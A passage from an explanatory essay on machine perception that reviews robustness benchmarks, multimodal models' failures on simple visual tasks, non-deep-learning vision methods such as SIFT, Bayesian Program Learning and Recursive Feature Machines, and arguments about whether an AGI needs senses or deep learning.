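Both gaps have since narrowed. DINOv3 scores 88.4% on ImageNet and 81.4% on ImageNetV2, a difference of 7 points. On ObjectNet it scores 79.0%, compared with 66.4% for DINOv2. Object detection has improved in a similar way. COCO-O contains the same kinds of object as COCO, but in paintings, sketches, bad weather and other unfamiliar conditions. Carion and colleagues report that Grounding DINO, an earlier detector, scored 45.7 on COCO and 35.3 on COCO-O, while SAM 3 scored 56.4 and 55.7.

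It is less clear why the gaps have narrowed. Networks that learn from billions of web images may have better features, or they may encounter fewer unfamiliar things. If the second explanation is right, they should do worse where web images are scarce, and there is some evidence that they do. *Taming SAM3 in the Wild* (2026) reports an average of 57.5 for SAM 3 on natural scenes and 39.1 on remote-sensing images.

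### Simple questions about pictures

Multimodal models are LLMs that also accept images. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) tested four of them on seven simple tasks, such as counting the places where two lines cross, naming the circled letter in a word, and following a coloured route on a subway map. The models averaged about 58%, and the best scored about 78%, on questions people should almost never get wrong. Giving the models worked examples or asking them to write out their reasoning did not help.

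ZeroBench, which Jonathan Roberts and colleagues released in 2025, consists of 100 much harder visual questions. All 20 models they tested scored 0%. But the researchers had discarded questions that leading models could answer, so the score shows that there are questions these models can't answer, not how common those questions are.

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) provide better human comparisons in *BabyVision*. They based 388 questions on children's textbooks and developmental tests, and gave all of them to 16 adults with university degrees. The table shows results for the two best models on some of the 22 question types.

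| Task | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling apart tangled lines | 100% | 83.3% | 55.6% |
| Solving a maze | 95.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| Finding two identical figures | 80.0% | 14.7% | 8.8% |
| Counting stacked blocks, some hidden | 100% | 20.5% | 15.9% |
| Continuing a pattern of rotations | 100% | 55.0% | 65.0% |
| All 388 questions | 94.1% | 49.7% | 34.4% |

Chen and colleagues also gave 20 questions to children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12, with 20 children in each group. Gemini scored higher than the average three-year-old but about 20 points lower than the six-year-olds, and most other models scored below the three-year-olds. The comparison is rough because the children all came from one school and each question is worth five points. The scores date from January 2026, and developers have released newer models since, so the best models may do better now.

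Other benchmarks had hidden this weakness because models could often answer the questions without the images. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a model scored 42.9% on MMMU, a set of college-level questions about images, when given only the text.

### Bad eyesight or bad reading?

A multimodal model typically has a vision network that turns the picture into features and an LLM that reads them. If the model miscounts crossing lines, the features may lack the information or the LLM may fail to use it. To find out which, researchers can remove the LLM and train a simple classifier directly on the features. *Vision language models are blind* did this and found that the features contained enough information to solve the tasks. In 2025, Stephanie Fu and colleagues made a similar comparison on tasks such as matching points between images and judging depth. The vision networks did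 well alone, but the complete models, reading the same features, fell to near chance.

SAM 3 has a related problem, although it has no chatbot attached. *Eye image segmentation using visual and concept prompts with Segment Anything Model* (2026) reports that SAM 3 could outline parts of an eye when someone indicated them on the image, but produced nothing for the words "iris" and "sclera". *Taming SAM3 in the Wild* raised the remote-sensing score from 39.1 to 52.1 by improving how the system represented each phrase, without changing SAM 3's weights. *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* (2026) tested it on seven tasks whose targets are often not ordinary object categories, such as camouflaged things. Simply overriding the network's prediction that the target was absent raised its average score from 46.5 to 61.8. In each case, the frozen network contained useful information that was missing from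 its response to the words.

Some errors do come from the vision network's features. In 2024, Shengbang Tong and colleagues searched for pairs of clearly different photographs to which CLIP, a widely used caption-trained network, gave almost identical features. Multimodal models that relied on CLIP did badly on questions about those differences, such as which way an animal was facing. An LLM cannot recover visual details that are missing from the features it receives, and the poor landmark scores of caption-trained networks suggest that their features leave out a lot of detail.

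Chen and colleagues attribute the failures to a bottleneck between vision and language, in which a model has to describe a curve or a solid shape in words and loses its exact form. In a follow-up, they asked image generators to draw the answers, for example by tracing the route through a maze, which should avoid the bottleneck. The best generator solved 18.3% of the problems and none of the mazes, so drawing clearly did not fix the failures, which raises doubt about the explanation. It could still be partly right, because the generators were different models and were given a different selection of questions.

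Outside researchers can't inspect the features inside the most capable commercial models, so they can't determine whether the visual part or the LLM is the weak one. Both parts are deep networks, which also matters when judging what deep learning can do. If the LLM is the weak part, the result is evidence against the way developers join vision to language, but little evidence against learned visual features.

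### Learning from a child's point of view

V-JEPA 2 was trained on a million hours of video, which would take more than a century to watch, while a two-year-old has been awake for perhaps 9,000 hours. To see how much a network can learn from a child's experience, researchers have used recordings from head-mounted cameras worn by small children.

Wai Keen Vong and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 61 hours of video recorded from one child between the ages of 6 and 25 months, about 1% of the child's waking life. The network learned to give similar features to a video frame and the words spoken at the time, using 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances. It was then given a word such as "ball" and had to pick the matching picture from four frames of the child's video. It was right 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned images, scored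 66.7%. When Vong and colleagues shuffled the utterances so that they no longer matched the frames, accuracy fell to 26.7%, so the network had learned from words and sights occurring together.

The network generalised less well to pictures of isolated objects against a white background, where its accuracy was 34.7%. It had the advantage of written transcripts, whereas a child must first find the words in a stream of sound. But it had only still frames of what the child happened to face, and it could not pick things up or choose where to look, as a child can.

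Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake (2024) trained networks on 200 hours of video from one child, without language. The best networks averaged about 70% of the performance of a strong network trained on ImageNet. Without any labels, they learned broad categories and could roughly locate objects, but they were less centred on objects than networks trained on ImageNet. Networks trained to fill in missing parts of a picture got the outline, colour and texture roughly right but the fine details wrong. Orhan and Lake got very similar results with video from two other children.

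It is unclear whether more video of this kind would close the gap. In 2021, Orhan estimated that the methods of the time would need between a million and a billion years of ordinary visual experience to match people on ImageNet. Two years later, he estimated that about 20,000 hours would be enough if the network and the image resolution grew along with the data. Both figures are extrapolations from much smaller experiments, and they differ so much largely because he allowed different things to grow. The second estimate also covers only naming objects in ordinary photographs. In 2021, he had found that matching people on distorted and unusual images would take even more experience than matching them on ImageNet.

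## Can machines perceive well without deep learning?

Although deep networks took over speech and image recognition, some hand-designed features are still in use, often as inputs to a deep network. A few research groups also still build systems that learn to perceive by other means. These systems have matched or beaten deep networks on handwritten characters and simple video games, usually with much less training data, but none has come close to matching them on ordinary photographs.

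### Hand-designed features still in use

OpenAI's Whisper receives sound as a log-mel spectrogram, which a fixed program computes from the raw audio. The program carries out the first three of the four steps for computing cepstral coefficients, stopping at the logarithm of the energy in each of 80 frequency bands. For 30 seconds of speech, this replaces 480,000 air-pressure readings with 3,000 frames of 80 numbers. The program omits the fourth step, which makes the numbers less correlated with one another. Gaussian mixtures worked better with that step, but deep networks can handle correlated inputs.

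Speech networks can work without a spectrogram, as wav2vec 2.0 does. In 2021, Neil Zeghidour and colleagues replaced the spectrogram's fixed mel bands with filters that training could adjust, and got somewhat better average results on eight sound-classification tasks. But Mark Anderson and colleagues found in 2023 that training barely moved such filters from their starting values, even when the filters did not start as mel bands. So mel bands may have lasted because they are a good enough starting point rather than because they are the best.

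SIFT is still used in three-dimensional reconstruction, in which a program uses overlapping photographs to work out the shape of a scene and where each camera stood. The standard program, COLMAP, uses SIFT to find the same points in different photographs. It then makes a rough estimate of the cameras and points, predicts where each point should appear in each photograph, and adjusts the estimate to reduce the prediction errors, a step called bundle adjustment.

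*Benchmarking Efficient & Effective Camera Pose Estimation Strategies for Novel View Synthesis* (Meza, Oswald and Sattler, 2026) compared COLMAP with networks that estimate the cameras and the scene directly. The table shows the share of cameras each system placed within a strict and a looser error limit, over 25 scenes with precisely measured camera positions.

| System | Within 1° and 5 cm | Within 5° and 10 cm | Average time |
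|---|---|---|---|
| COLMAP with SIFT | 77.4% | 83.1% | 88 s |
| COLMAP with learned features and matching | 57.7% | 73.2% | 199 s |
| VGGT-Ω, the best direct network | 55.5% | 84.6% | 2 s |

SIFT alone doesn't explain the result in the first row. The standard program used up to twice as many features per image as the version in the second row, and it had its own highly optimised matching software. When Meza and colleagues put SIFT into the same matching pipeline as the learned features, SIFT did worse than the best learned features. The photographs also overlapped well and had steady lighting, which makes matching easier. Still, the result fits earlier comparisons cited in *Consensus Capture in Reference-Based UAV Video Stabilization* (2026), in which carefully tuned classical pipelines remained competitive with learned ones.

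Meza and colleagues tested a hybrid method on nine scenes, refining VGGT-Ω's first estimate with feature matching and bundle adjustment. The hybrid gave the most accurate renderings of almost every scene, in less time than standard COLMAP. The geometry of a camera is known exactly, so training a network to learn it from examples adds little.

Learned features had already challenged SIFT at matching by 2014. In *Descriptor Matching with Convolutional Neural Networks*, Fischer, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2014) expected features trained on ImageNet to do badly at matching image patches, but these features beat SIFT by about as much as SIFT beat raw pixels, except on blurred images. SIFT was faster, taking 3 milliseconds per patch on an ordinary processor, while the ImageNet network took 11. In *A practical guide to CNNs and Fisher Vectors for image instance retrieval*, Chandrasekhar, Lin and colleagues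 (2015) compared network features with SIFT-based Fisher vectors for finding photographs of the same object or place. They found that neither was always better and that combining them often helped. The network features failed quickly when the photograph was rotated. SIFT avoids this by turning each patch to a standard orientation before describing it.

### The scattering transform

The scattering transform, which Stéphane Mallat developed around 2012, has the structure of a convolutional network but nothing to train. Its filters are wavelets, short waves of various sizes and angles defined by fixed formulas. After each filter, the transform takes the absolute value of the response and averages over a neighbourhood.

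Suppose a row of pixels alternates between 20 and 100. A filter that subtracts each pixel from the next gives 80, −80, 80, −80, which averages to 0. The absolute values average to 80, and they still do if the stripes move by one pixel. But averaging discards information, so the repeating responses 80, 80, 0, 0 and 80, 0, 80, 0 both average to 40. The transform therefore filters the absolute values again before averaging them. Subtracting neighbours and averaging the absolute differences gives 40 for the first pattern and 80 for the second, which tells them apart.

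With a simple classifier on top, the scattering transform did about as well on handwritten digits as the convolutional networks of its day. On ImageNet, it needs learned layers above it. In 2017, Edouard Oyallon and colleagues put a ten-layer network on top and got a top-5 error of 11.4%, comparable to a fully learned 18-layer network. On small subsets of CIFAR-10, their hybrid did better than fully learned networks. The first layers of an image network can evidently be designed by hand with little loss of accuracy, which makes sense because training tends to produce edge filters there anyway. Nobody has found formulas that could replace the later layers.

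### Characters as pen strokes

In 2015, Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum introduced Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), which represents a handwritten character as a short program for drawing it. The program lists the strokes, the simple pen movements in each stroke, and how the strokes connect, such as "the second starts halfway along the first". BPL scores an explanation of an image by multiplying three probabilities:

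score = P(strokes and connections) × P(this writer's version, given the strokes) × P(pixels, given this version)

BPL learned these probabilities from 964 characters in 30 alphabets, with recordings of how people drew them. When shown one example of an unfamiliar character, it searches for the five drawing programs that best explain the example. To judge whether another image shows the same character, it adjusts those programs to the new image and checks how well they fit.

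The main test was to match a new drawing to one of 20 characters from an unfamiliar alphabet, given a single example of each. BPL was wrong 3.3% of the time, people 4.5%, and the best deep network in the comparison 8.0%. A later deep network had an error rate of 1.5%, but it had more characters to learn from. In a 2019 review of the field, Lake and colleagues also reported results with only five training alphabets. BPL's error rate rose to just 4.2%, while a simple convolutional network's was 23.2%.

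BPL needs little data because its designers built in the assumption that characters consist of strokes. That assumption is correct for handwriting but useless for a photograph of a dog. BPL's training data also included pen movements, which the convolutional networks were not given.

### Reading distorted text

The Recursive Cortical Network (RCN) makes a weaker assumption, that objects have outlines and surfaces. Dileep George and colleagues at the company Vicarious described it in 2017. It is a probabilistic model, not a deep network trained by gradient descent as its name might suggest. It builds outlines from smaller pieces of contour, which can shift slightly. Links between neighbouring pieces make them move together, so a letter can bend without breaking apart. An upward pass through the levels identifies candidate letters, and a downward pass checks whether each candidate accounts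 for the contours in the image. If two letters overlap, the model can assign each contour to one of them and then look for a combination that fits the whole image.

George and colleagues tested RCN on text CAPTCHAs, the distorted words that websites used to keep out automated programs. Trained on about five clean examples of each character, RCN solved 66.6% of reCAPTCHA puzzles. A convolutional network solved about 90%, but it had trained on 2.3 million labelled puzzles. Increasing the spacing between letters by 15% reduced the convolutional network's score to 38% but improved RCN's. RCN also slightly outperformed a leading Google system at reading words cropped from street photographs. Letters suit RCN's design unusually well because their outlines alone identify them.

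### Inferring the scene behind an image

Inverse graphics is a more general version of the same idea. A graphics program turns a description of a scene into an image, and inverse graphics searches for the scene description that would produce the image it was given. By Bayes' rule:

P(scene given image) ∝ P(scene) × P(image given scene)

A small dark disc in an image might be a small ball nearby or a bigger ball far away. Both produce the same pixels, so the program has to rely on which scene is more likely apart from the image. COLMAP's bundle adjustment is a limited form of inverse graphics, with points in place of whole objects.

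The search takes a lot of computation. An object's pose is described by six numbers, three for position and three for rotation. With ten candidate values for each number, one object has a million possible poses, and three objects have a billion billion combinations. Practical systems therefore need good first guesses. In 2021, Nishad Gothoskar and colleagues presented 3DP3, which finds the poses of known household objects in images that include depth. It can take its first guesses from a deep network and then correct them by checking which objects touch or hide one another. It estimated poses more accurately than the deep networks in their comparison. But it needs a model of each object's shape, and no one has supplied models for thousands of the things on an ordinary street.

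### Learning features without backpropagation

The random hierarchies and parity tasks showed that a kernel method with a fixed measure of similarity can need far more examples than a network that learns features. Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan and colleagues removed this restriction with Recursive Feature Machines (RFMs), published in *Science* in 2024. An RFM learns its measure of similarity by repeating three steps:

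1. Fit a kernel method to the training examples by solving a set of linear equations.
2. At each example, calculate how fast the prediction changes as each input changes.
3. Give more weight to differences in the inputs that matter, then fit again.

For the third step, the program multiplies the slopes from step 2 together in pairs and averages the products over all the examples:

M = average of (slopes × slopesᵀ)

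squared distance between x and z = (x − z)ᵀ M (x − z)

Suppose the slope for one input is 3 at half the examples and −3 at the rest, and the slope for another is 0.1 at half and −0.1 at the rest, with signs unrelated to those of the first. Both slopes average zero, but their squares average 9 and 0.01. So a difference in the first input now counts 900 times as much towards the squared distance as the same difference in the second. M also records which inputs matter in combination, since it includes products of the slopes for different inputs.

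Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that the weights in the layers of trained networks closely resemble the same kind of matrix, which suggests that feature learning in deep networks doesn't depend specifically on backpropagation. RFMs also had the best average accuracy in a comparison on 121 tabular datasets. The team's image tests used small pictures, such as cropped faces. Daniel Beaglehole and colleagues later built a multilayer convolutional version that learned edge detectors and did much better than convolutional kernel methods with fixed features.

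The basic method is difficult to use with large datasets or large images. A full table of similarities between ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs would have 1.44 trillion entries, and M would have more than 20 billion entries for images of the size AlexNet took. Approximations can reduce both numbers, but no one has yet shown that RFMs can match deep networks on ImageNet.

### Moving sensors and simple games

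Monty is a system from the Thousand Brains Project, which grew out of Jeff Hawkins's company Numenta. Its sensor sees only a small patch of an object at a time and must move to learn more. Monty stores features such as surface curvature and colour at positions relative to the object. To recognise something, it keeps a list of possible objects and orientations and tests them with each movement. A curved patch might belong to a mug or a can, but if the sensor moves round the side and finds a handle, Monty rules out the can. Several sensors can share their lists to reach an answer faster.

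Niels Leadholm and colleagues tested Monty in 2025 on 77 household objects in a simulator. It learned the objects one after another without forgetting earlier ones, whereas a standard deep network forgot them. But people chose the curvature and colour measurements it used, and 77 isolated objects are a much simpler test than a cluttered kitchen.

AXIOM, which Conor Heins and colleagues at the company VERSES presented in 2025, learns to play simple video games without gradient descent. It treats each pixel as five numbers, two for position and three for colour, and groups the pixels into objects with a Gaussian mixture, the kind of model that older speech recognisers used. Other mixtures learn what types of object there are, how they move, and what happens when they meet. For example, one rule might move a ball two pixels right at each step until it hits a paddle, after which another rule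 moves it two pixels left. AXIOM adds a rule when its existing ones explain an event badly, merges redundant rules, and plans its moves with the resulting model.

After 10,000 steps in each of ten games, AXIOM scored as well as or better than two strong deep learning systems, DreamerV3 and BBF. VERSES, which built AXIOM, also designed the games, which show simple coloured shapes on plain backgrounds. AXIOM groups pixels into objects by position and colour. This works well on such images, but would split a patterned object, such as a zebra, into separate pieces.

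### Vision programs written by language models

Writing a conventional vision program used to take an expert weeks, which limited how many anyone could try. Language models can now write and test dozens in an afternoon. The resulting programs may run without a neural network, even though a deep network wrote them.

The most direct comparison comes from Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Image Segmentation Is Now Just Another Coding Task*. They gave four coding agents labelled medical images and asked for programs to outline organs, blood vessels or tumours. In one condition, the agents could use only classical methods, with no neural networks. In another, they could also train networks from scratch on an ordinary processor. The score is the Dice coefficient:

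Dice = 2 × overlap ÷ (predicted area + correct area)

If the two outlines each cover 100 pixels and share 80 of them, the score is 0.8. The table compares the agents' best programs with nnU-Net, a standard deep learning system trained on a graphics processor.

| Task | Without networks | Networks allowed | nnU-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAMUS (heart ultrasound) | 0.876 | 0.916 | 0.921 |
| FeEcho4D (heart ultrasound) | 0.749 | 0.757 | 0.719 |
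| CardioMassTTE-1151 (masses in the heart) | 0.483 | 0.766 | 0.804 |
| ARCADE (segments of the coronary arteries) | 0.190 | 0.354 | 0.356 |
| Average of nine 2D tasks | 0.494 | 0.602 | 0.605 |
| Average of four 3D tasks | 0.685 | 0.664 | 0.779 |

The classical programs got 82% of nnU-Net's score on the 2D tasks and 88% on the 3D tasks. They came close to nnU-Net on the two heart ultrasound sets but fell far behind on masses and artery segments, perhaps because masses vary so much and neighbouring artery segments look alike. On the 2D tasks, allowing networks improved the result in all 22 matched comparisons, by 0.113 on average. The agents had eight hours when networks were allowed and only four otherwise, but half the classical sessions finished within 1.8 hours, so the shorter limit probably doesn't explain the gap. In 3D, where training is slow on an ordinary processor, the best classical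 programs did slightly better than the best networks the agents could train.

Classical programs are most attractive when there are hardly any labelled images. Du, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *CVEvolve*, had Claude Opus 4.6 write programs for analysing X-ray images. Claude had one labelled image for developing a program to find bright spots in a diffraction pattern. The chosen program scored 0.788 on a second image, compared with 0.298 for a simple baseline, on a scale that penalises both missed spots and false alarms. As Claude kept refining the program, its score on the first image rose close to a perfect 1 but its score on the second fell, which shows that a program with no trained network can still overfit.

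Du and colleagues did not compare their first three classical programs with deep networks. In a fourth task, aligning images from two cameras, they required the use of a network. The chosen program combined one with SIFT and other classical steps, and its average error was 0.57, compared with 1.38 for a purely classical baseline. But the agent had spent several rounds improving the hybrid, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the network.

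On abstract puzzles, programs can do nearly as well as the model that writes them. In a Bongard problem, six drawings follow a rule and six others break it or follow a different one. Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues (2026), in *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning*, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the rule and some of the drawings, then had it write programs to classify the rest. A separate procedure set numerical thresholds, such as how stretched a shape must be to count as "elongated". The programs were right 82.1% of the time, compared with 83.5% when the model classified the drawings directly and 86.5% when the system used both methods. Programs did better on spatial relations and worse on general concepts.

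When a language model writes a program to solve a visual puzzle, a high score may not show that the program can perceive, because the model may have already worked out the answer from the picture. In *Solve Vision with Code*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a picture and an instruction and had them write programs that drew the solution as a video. The best agent scored 0.923 on 500 computer-generated puzzles, and the best video-generating network scored 0.670. But some of the programs only drew answers that the model had already worked out. Others analysed the picture as they ran and could solve a different puzzle of the same type, and only these are evidence of perception without a network. Luo and colleagues found them most often in tasks about perceiving or transforming objects. They caution that many of the perception tasks involve locating and measuring coloured objects,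 which conventional code can do exactly.

*ENPIRE* (2026) reports that a coding agent without direct access to images solved a simplified robot task, pushing an object into place, using only text logs and whatever its own code could extract from the images. The paper suggests that the logs supplied much of the information. By contrast, *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (2025) describes programs that call a vision-language model whenever they need to recognise something, so they add explicit logic to deep learning rather than replace it.

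### Which of these are successors?

A successor to deep learning would also learn several levels of features from data, but without deep networks trained by gradient descent. Most of these methods do not fully meet that definition.

| Method | What it learns from data | Successor? |
|---|---|---|
| Mel bands, SIFT, scattering transform | Nothing | No |
| Bayesian Program Learning | Pen movements and how they combine, within levels that people defined | Partly |
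| Recursive Cortical Network | Pieces of contour at several levels, starting from fixed edge filters | Yes |
| Inverse graphics | Sometimes object shapes, but often people supply them | Usually not |
| Recursive Feature Machines | Which inputs matter, and in what combinations | Only the versions with several layers |
| Monty | Object shapes, described with fixed features | Not yet |
| AXIOM | Objects, types and rules of motion, within levels that people defined | Partly |
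| Programs written by language models | Mostly thresholds and settings | No |

The stacked layers of simple unsupervised features that Coates and Ng built would also qualify, though deep networks soon passed them.

### Could less investment explain the gap?

Other methods outperform deep learning when data is scarce and someone can specify in advance what the images are made of, such as strokes, outlines or coloured blobs. They do worse on open-ended photographs, whose components nobody can list in advance. Deep learning has also had far more money, researchers and specialised hardware, so part of the gap might come from neglect of the other methods.

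Neglect is a weak explanation for why hand-designed features lost to deep networks. Most of the field was working on these features in 2012, when a team of three beat them with a deep network using the same contest photographs. The experiment by Cao and colleagues also tests this explanation. The same agents wrote both kinds of program and could draw on decades of published classical methods, but the networks still won every 2D comparison.

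The explanation is more plausible for methods that learn. Convolutional networks were once known mainly for reading digits. RCN may be in a similar position, since nobody has tried to train it at anything like ImageNet's scale. Hardware could be part of the reason. Sara Hooker argued in 2020 that research ideas often succeed because they suit the available chips, and graphics processors are much better at large, regular multiplications than at searches with many branches.

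But money alone would not remove the rivals' main limitations. Someone would have to find a way for BPL to discover parts other than strokes, or for inverse graphics to learn the shapes of thousands of unfamiliar objects. Convolutional networks moved from digits to photographs more easily because much the same training method kept working as the networks and datasets grew. None of the rivals has yet shown such steady improvement on natural images.

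## Would any AGI need deep learning or a successor for its senses?

Deep networks have no close rival on ordinary photographs, so it is tempting to conclude that every AGI will need them, or something much like them, in order to see and hear. The argument goes like this:

1. An AGI must handle raw sensory data, such as pixels and air-pressure readings.
2. Handling such data takes high-level features, such as "there is a face here".
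3. People cannot write formulas for these features that work well enough.
4. Only learning in several levels can find them.
5. So an AGI needs deep learning or a successor that also learns in levels.

The safest premise is that perception requires high-level features, because a system that recognises a face in both sunlight and shade must detect features of the face that stay the same when the light changes. A robot can sometimes avoid this problem, for example by reading barcodes on a warehouse floor, but a machine that needed a barcode on every cup and door would not match human vision.

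### An AGI that only reads and writes

Whether an AGI needs senses depends partly on how AGI is defined. The test by Hendrycks and colleagues requires sight and hearing, while the definition in OpenAI's Charter might not. Some critics of language models go further and claim that a system without senses could not really think or understand. Brenden Lake, one of the inventors of BPL, and Gregory Murphy argue that word meanings must be grounded in perception and action, in machines as well as in people.

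The philosopher David Chalmers argues against this in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024). He imagines a "pure thinker", a being that can think but has never had senses or even mental images. Avicenna described something close to one in the eleventh century, a man created floating in empty air, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart, who would still be sure that he exists. Chalmers's own example is a computer that starts with the thought that one plus one is two and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. Such a machine seems conceivable, and he takes whatever is conceivable to be possible unless someone finds a reason it isn't.

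An AGI might need senses if thought depends on the senses, the environment or the body, as some theories hold. Chalmers distinguishes a weak version of each theory, on which some thoughts depend on these things, from a strong version, on which all thoughts do. The concept of red, for example, probably depends on seeing. But only the strong version rules out a thinker without senses, and its defenders would have to show that even a machine's concept of two depends on the senses. Chalmers thinks the evidence favours the weak versions, though he admits that his arguments are quick and "far from conclusive".

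A pure thinker still could not fully grasp "red" or "painful", or pick out a particular cup as *this* cup. It arguably could not think about water or Barack Obama either, because nothing would connect it to them. Chalmers argues that language would supply that connection, so a system that read enough about Obama could think about him much as people think about someone they know only from newspapers.

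Some evidence suggests that the missing senses matter less than one might expect. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on law exams and similar tests with and without the ability to process images, and Chalmers notes that the scores were typically equal or very close. He also cites a finding by Ellie Pavlick and colleagues that models trained only on text arrange colours in nearly the same pattern as models also trained on images.

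But exams mostly test things that people have already put into words. A system that learns from text gets many of its high-level features ready-made, because the word "cow" applies whatever the lighting, the breed or the direction the animal is facing. A text-only AGI would still depend on what other people had perceived, but it wouldn't need senses of its own, so the argument from the senses doesn't cover every possible AGI. Such an AGI may still need deep learning, since the language models that do well on these exams are deep networks.

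### A child's eyesight and the text of the internet

LeCun defends the senses with a comparison of data. In an interview that the Chinese technology site IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* reports, he compared the text that trains a large language model with what a child sees by the age of four. (A token is a word or a piece of one.)

text: 20 to 30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes = 60 to 90 terabytes

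sight: 16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes = 115 terabytes

He rounds both to about 100 terabytes. At a summit in India in February 2026, he concluded that "we cannot reach human-level intelligence by training only on text", according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*.

The comparison used to favour sight much more strongly. In a 2023 post quoted in Business Today's *‘Humans get a lot smarter than that’*, LeCun gave a two-year-old 30 times as much data as a language model. A version in Le (2025), *Model Distillation*, gives a four-year-old 50 times as much. The figure for text has since risen, but the figure for sight has changed more. The older versions assumed that each of two million optic nerve fibres carries ten bytes a second, while the current one works out at one byte a second. At the old rate, the four-year-old would have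 1,150 terabytes. The new rate seems better supported, since Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006 that a human retina sends roughly 10 million bits a second, or 2.5 megabytes a second for both eyes. This leaves little support for the claim in Dina (2026), *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, that a four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT.

The total also depends on where one measures. A forum post, *Data and “tokens” a 30 year old human “trains” on*, counts signals at the eye's light-sensitive cells, before the retina compresses them, and gets 162.5 megabytes a second. At that rate, the same four years come to more than 9,000 terabytes.

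Bytes are also a poor measure of how much there is to learn. By LeCun's arithmetic, a child who stares at a blank wall for an hour receives 7.2 gigabytes, as much as 2.4 billion tokens of text, or roughly 18,000 novels. LeCun accepts that video is highly redundant, but replies that self-supervised learning needs redundancy. He has a point, since a network can predict the hidden part of a ball's path only because the visible parts contain some of the same information, and it could learn nothing from pure noise. But redundancy also means that each extra byte adds less. And much of what isn't redundant is the kind of unpredictable detail that LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026) says a system should discard. If most of the 115 terabytes is repetition or detail to discard, the total is a poor guide to how much a child learns from seeing.

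The conclusion would not follow even if the figures were exact, because equal amounts of data could just as well suggest that text is enough. LeCun's case depends on a different claim, that people seldom write down some facts about the physical world, such as how a cup tips when someone pushes it near the rim. That claim is plausible, but counting bytes doesn't support it. The comparison also applies to fewer and fewer of the systems in use, since many leading language models now train on images as well.

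### Growing up blind

People born blind are strong evidence against the view that intelligence depends on large amounts of visual data. They receive none of the 115 terabytes, yet blindness by itself does not lower general intelligence. Nicholas Saunderson lost his sight to smallpox at about the age of one, became Lucasian Professor of Mathematics at Cambridge in 1711, and lectured on optics. In 2003, Amir Amedi and colleagues found that people blind from birth remembered words better than sighted people, and that brain areas that normally handle vision were active in the blind participants as they recalled the words.

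Blind people also know a lot about what things look like. Judy Kim and colleagues reported in 2021 that blind adults did not always know the typical colour of an object, but reasoned about colour much as sighted adults did. For example, they judged that two stop signs would be the same colour while two cars might not be. This supports Chalmers's view that language can supply most of the structure of a sense, even if it cannot supply the experience.

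Children's experience of language raises the same problem for LeCun. *AI Learning Efficiency* calculates that a child who heard 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day would hear about 105 million words in four years, which it calls a ludicrous overestimate. A language model trained on 20 trillion tokens gets more than 100,000 times as many. Blind children learn to talk too, which counts against the explanation that sight makes up the difference. A comment on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* therefore argues that comparisons of human sensory data with language models' training data should include blind and deafblind people.

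Blind people show that general intelligence doesn't require any one stream of sensory data, even the largest. This doesn't mean that an intelligence could develop with no senses at all. Blind children hear, touch and move, and Chalmers points out that Helen Keller, who became deaf and blind as a small child, still had touch, taste and smell. He thinks a human with no working senses from birth would very likely never learn to think. Blind people also inherit brains that evolved in ancestors who could see, so evolution may have supplied some of what sight would have.

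### Features that no person could write

Suppose the AGI does have to see. Decades of failed attempts support the premise that people cannot write good enough formulas for high-level features, but the premise covers only people, and an AGI might be a far better programmer. The coding agents of 2026 already write vision programs that don't use neural networks, though these programs do worse than deep networks on most tasks.

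It matters how the AGI would know what to write. A program that names 200 species of bird has to contain, in some form, whatever distinguishes each species from the rest. The AGI could get part of this from field guides, which use phrases such as "white wing bar". But it would also need formulas, which field guides don't contain, for recognizing a "wing" and a "bar" from every angle and in any light. If the AGI found these by studying photographs, writing drafts and correcting the mistakes, it would be learning several levels of features from data. Its method would then be a successor to deep learning, and the argument's conclusion would still be true.

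An AGI could do without deep learning or a successor only if it worked out the features without such data, perhaps from optics, anatomy and written descriptions. This might be possible, because physics determines how a wing reflects light, and graphics programs use the same physics to draw one. Nobody knows how much a very capable reasoner could work out this way.

### The brain as an existence proof

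The brain is the only system we know of that has general intelligence, and it sees well without artificial networks. Whether it supports the premise about learning in several levels depends on how similar the visual cortex is to a deep network, how the cortex learns, and how much of it is innate.

The visual cortex has levels. Signals from the eyes first reach an area called V1, where many cells respond to edges, then pass through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), where some cells respond to faces and other objects. To compare IT with a deep network, researchers record how a monkey's IT neurons respond to a set of images and give the network the same images. For each neuron, they fit a weighted sum of the network's units to its responses, then test the fit on images they held back.

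*Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (Yamins, Hong and colleagues, 2014) found that networks that were better at categorising objects also better predicted the responses of individual neurons in inferior temporal (IT) cortex, even though the networks' features came from training on objects and not on brain data. Later work, summarised in *STSBench*, found that early layers best predict V1 and later layers best predict V4 and IT. Evolution and gradient descent seemed to have reached the same solution, perhaps because only one good solution exists.

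The match has since got worse. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) reports that networks predicted IT better as their accuracy on ImageNet rose to about 70%, when they explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. Networks more accurate than that have predicted IT less well. EVA-02, a 2023 network that was more accurate than people on a carefully relabelled version of ImageNet, predicted IT no better than MobileNetV3, a network from 2019. Linsley and colleagues suspect that the newer networks rely on clues that people ignore, such as backgrounds and watermarks. When they trained networks to rely on the parts of an image that people consider important, the match with IT improved, so deep networks don't have to diverge from the brain.

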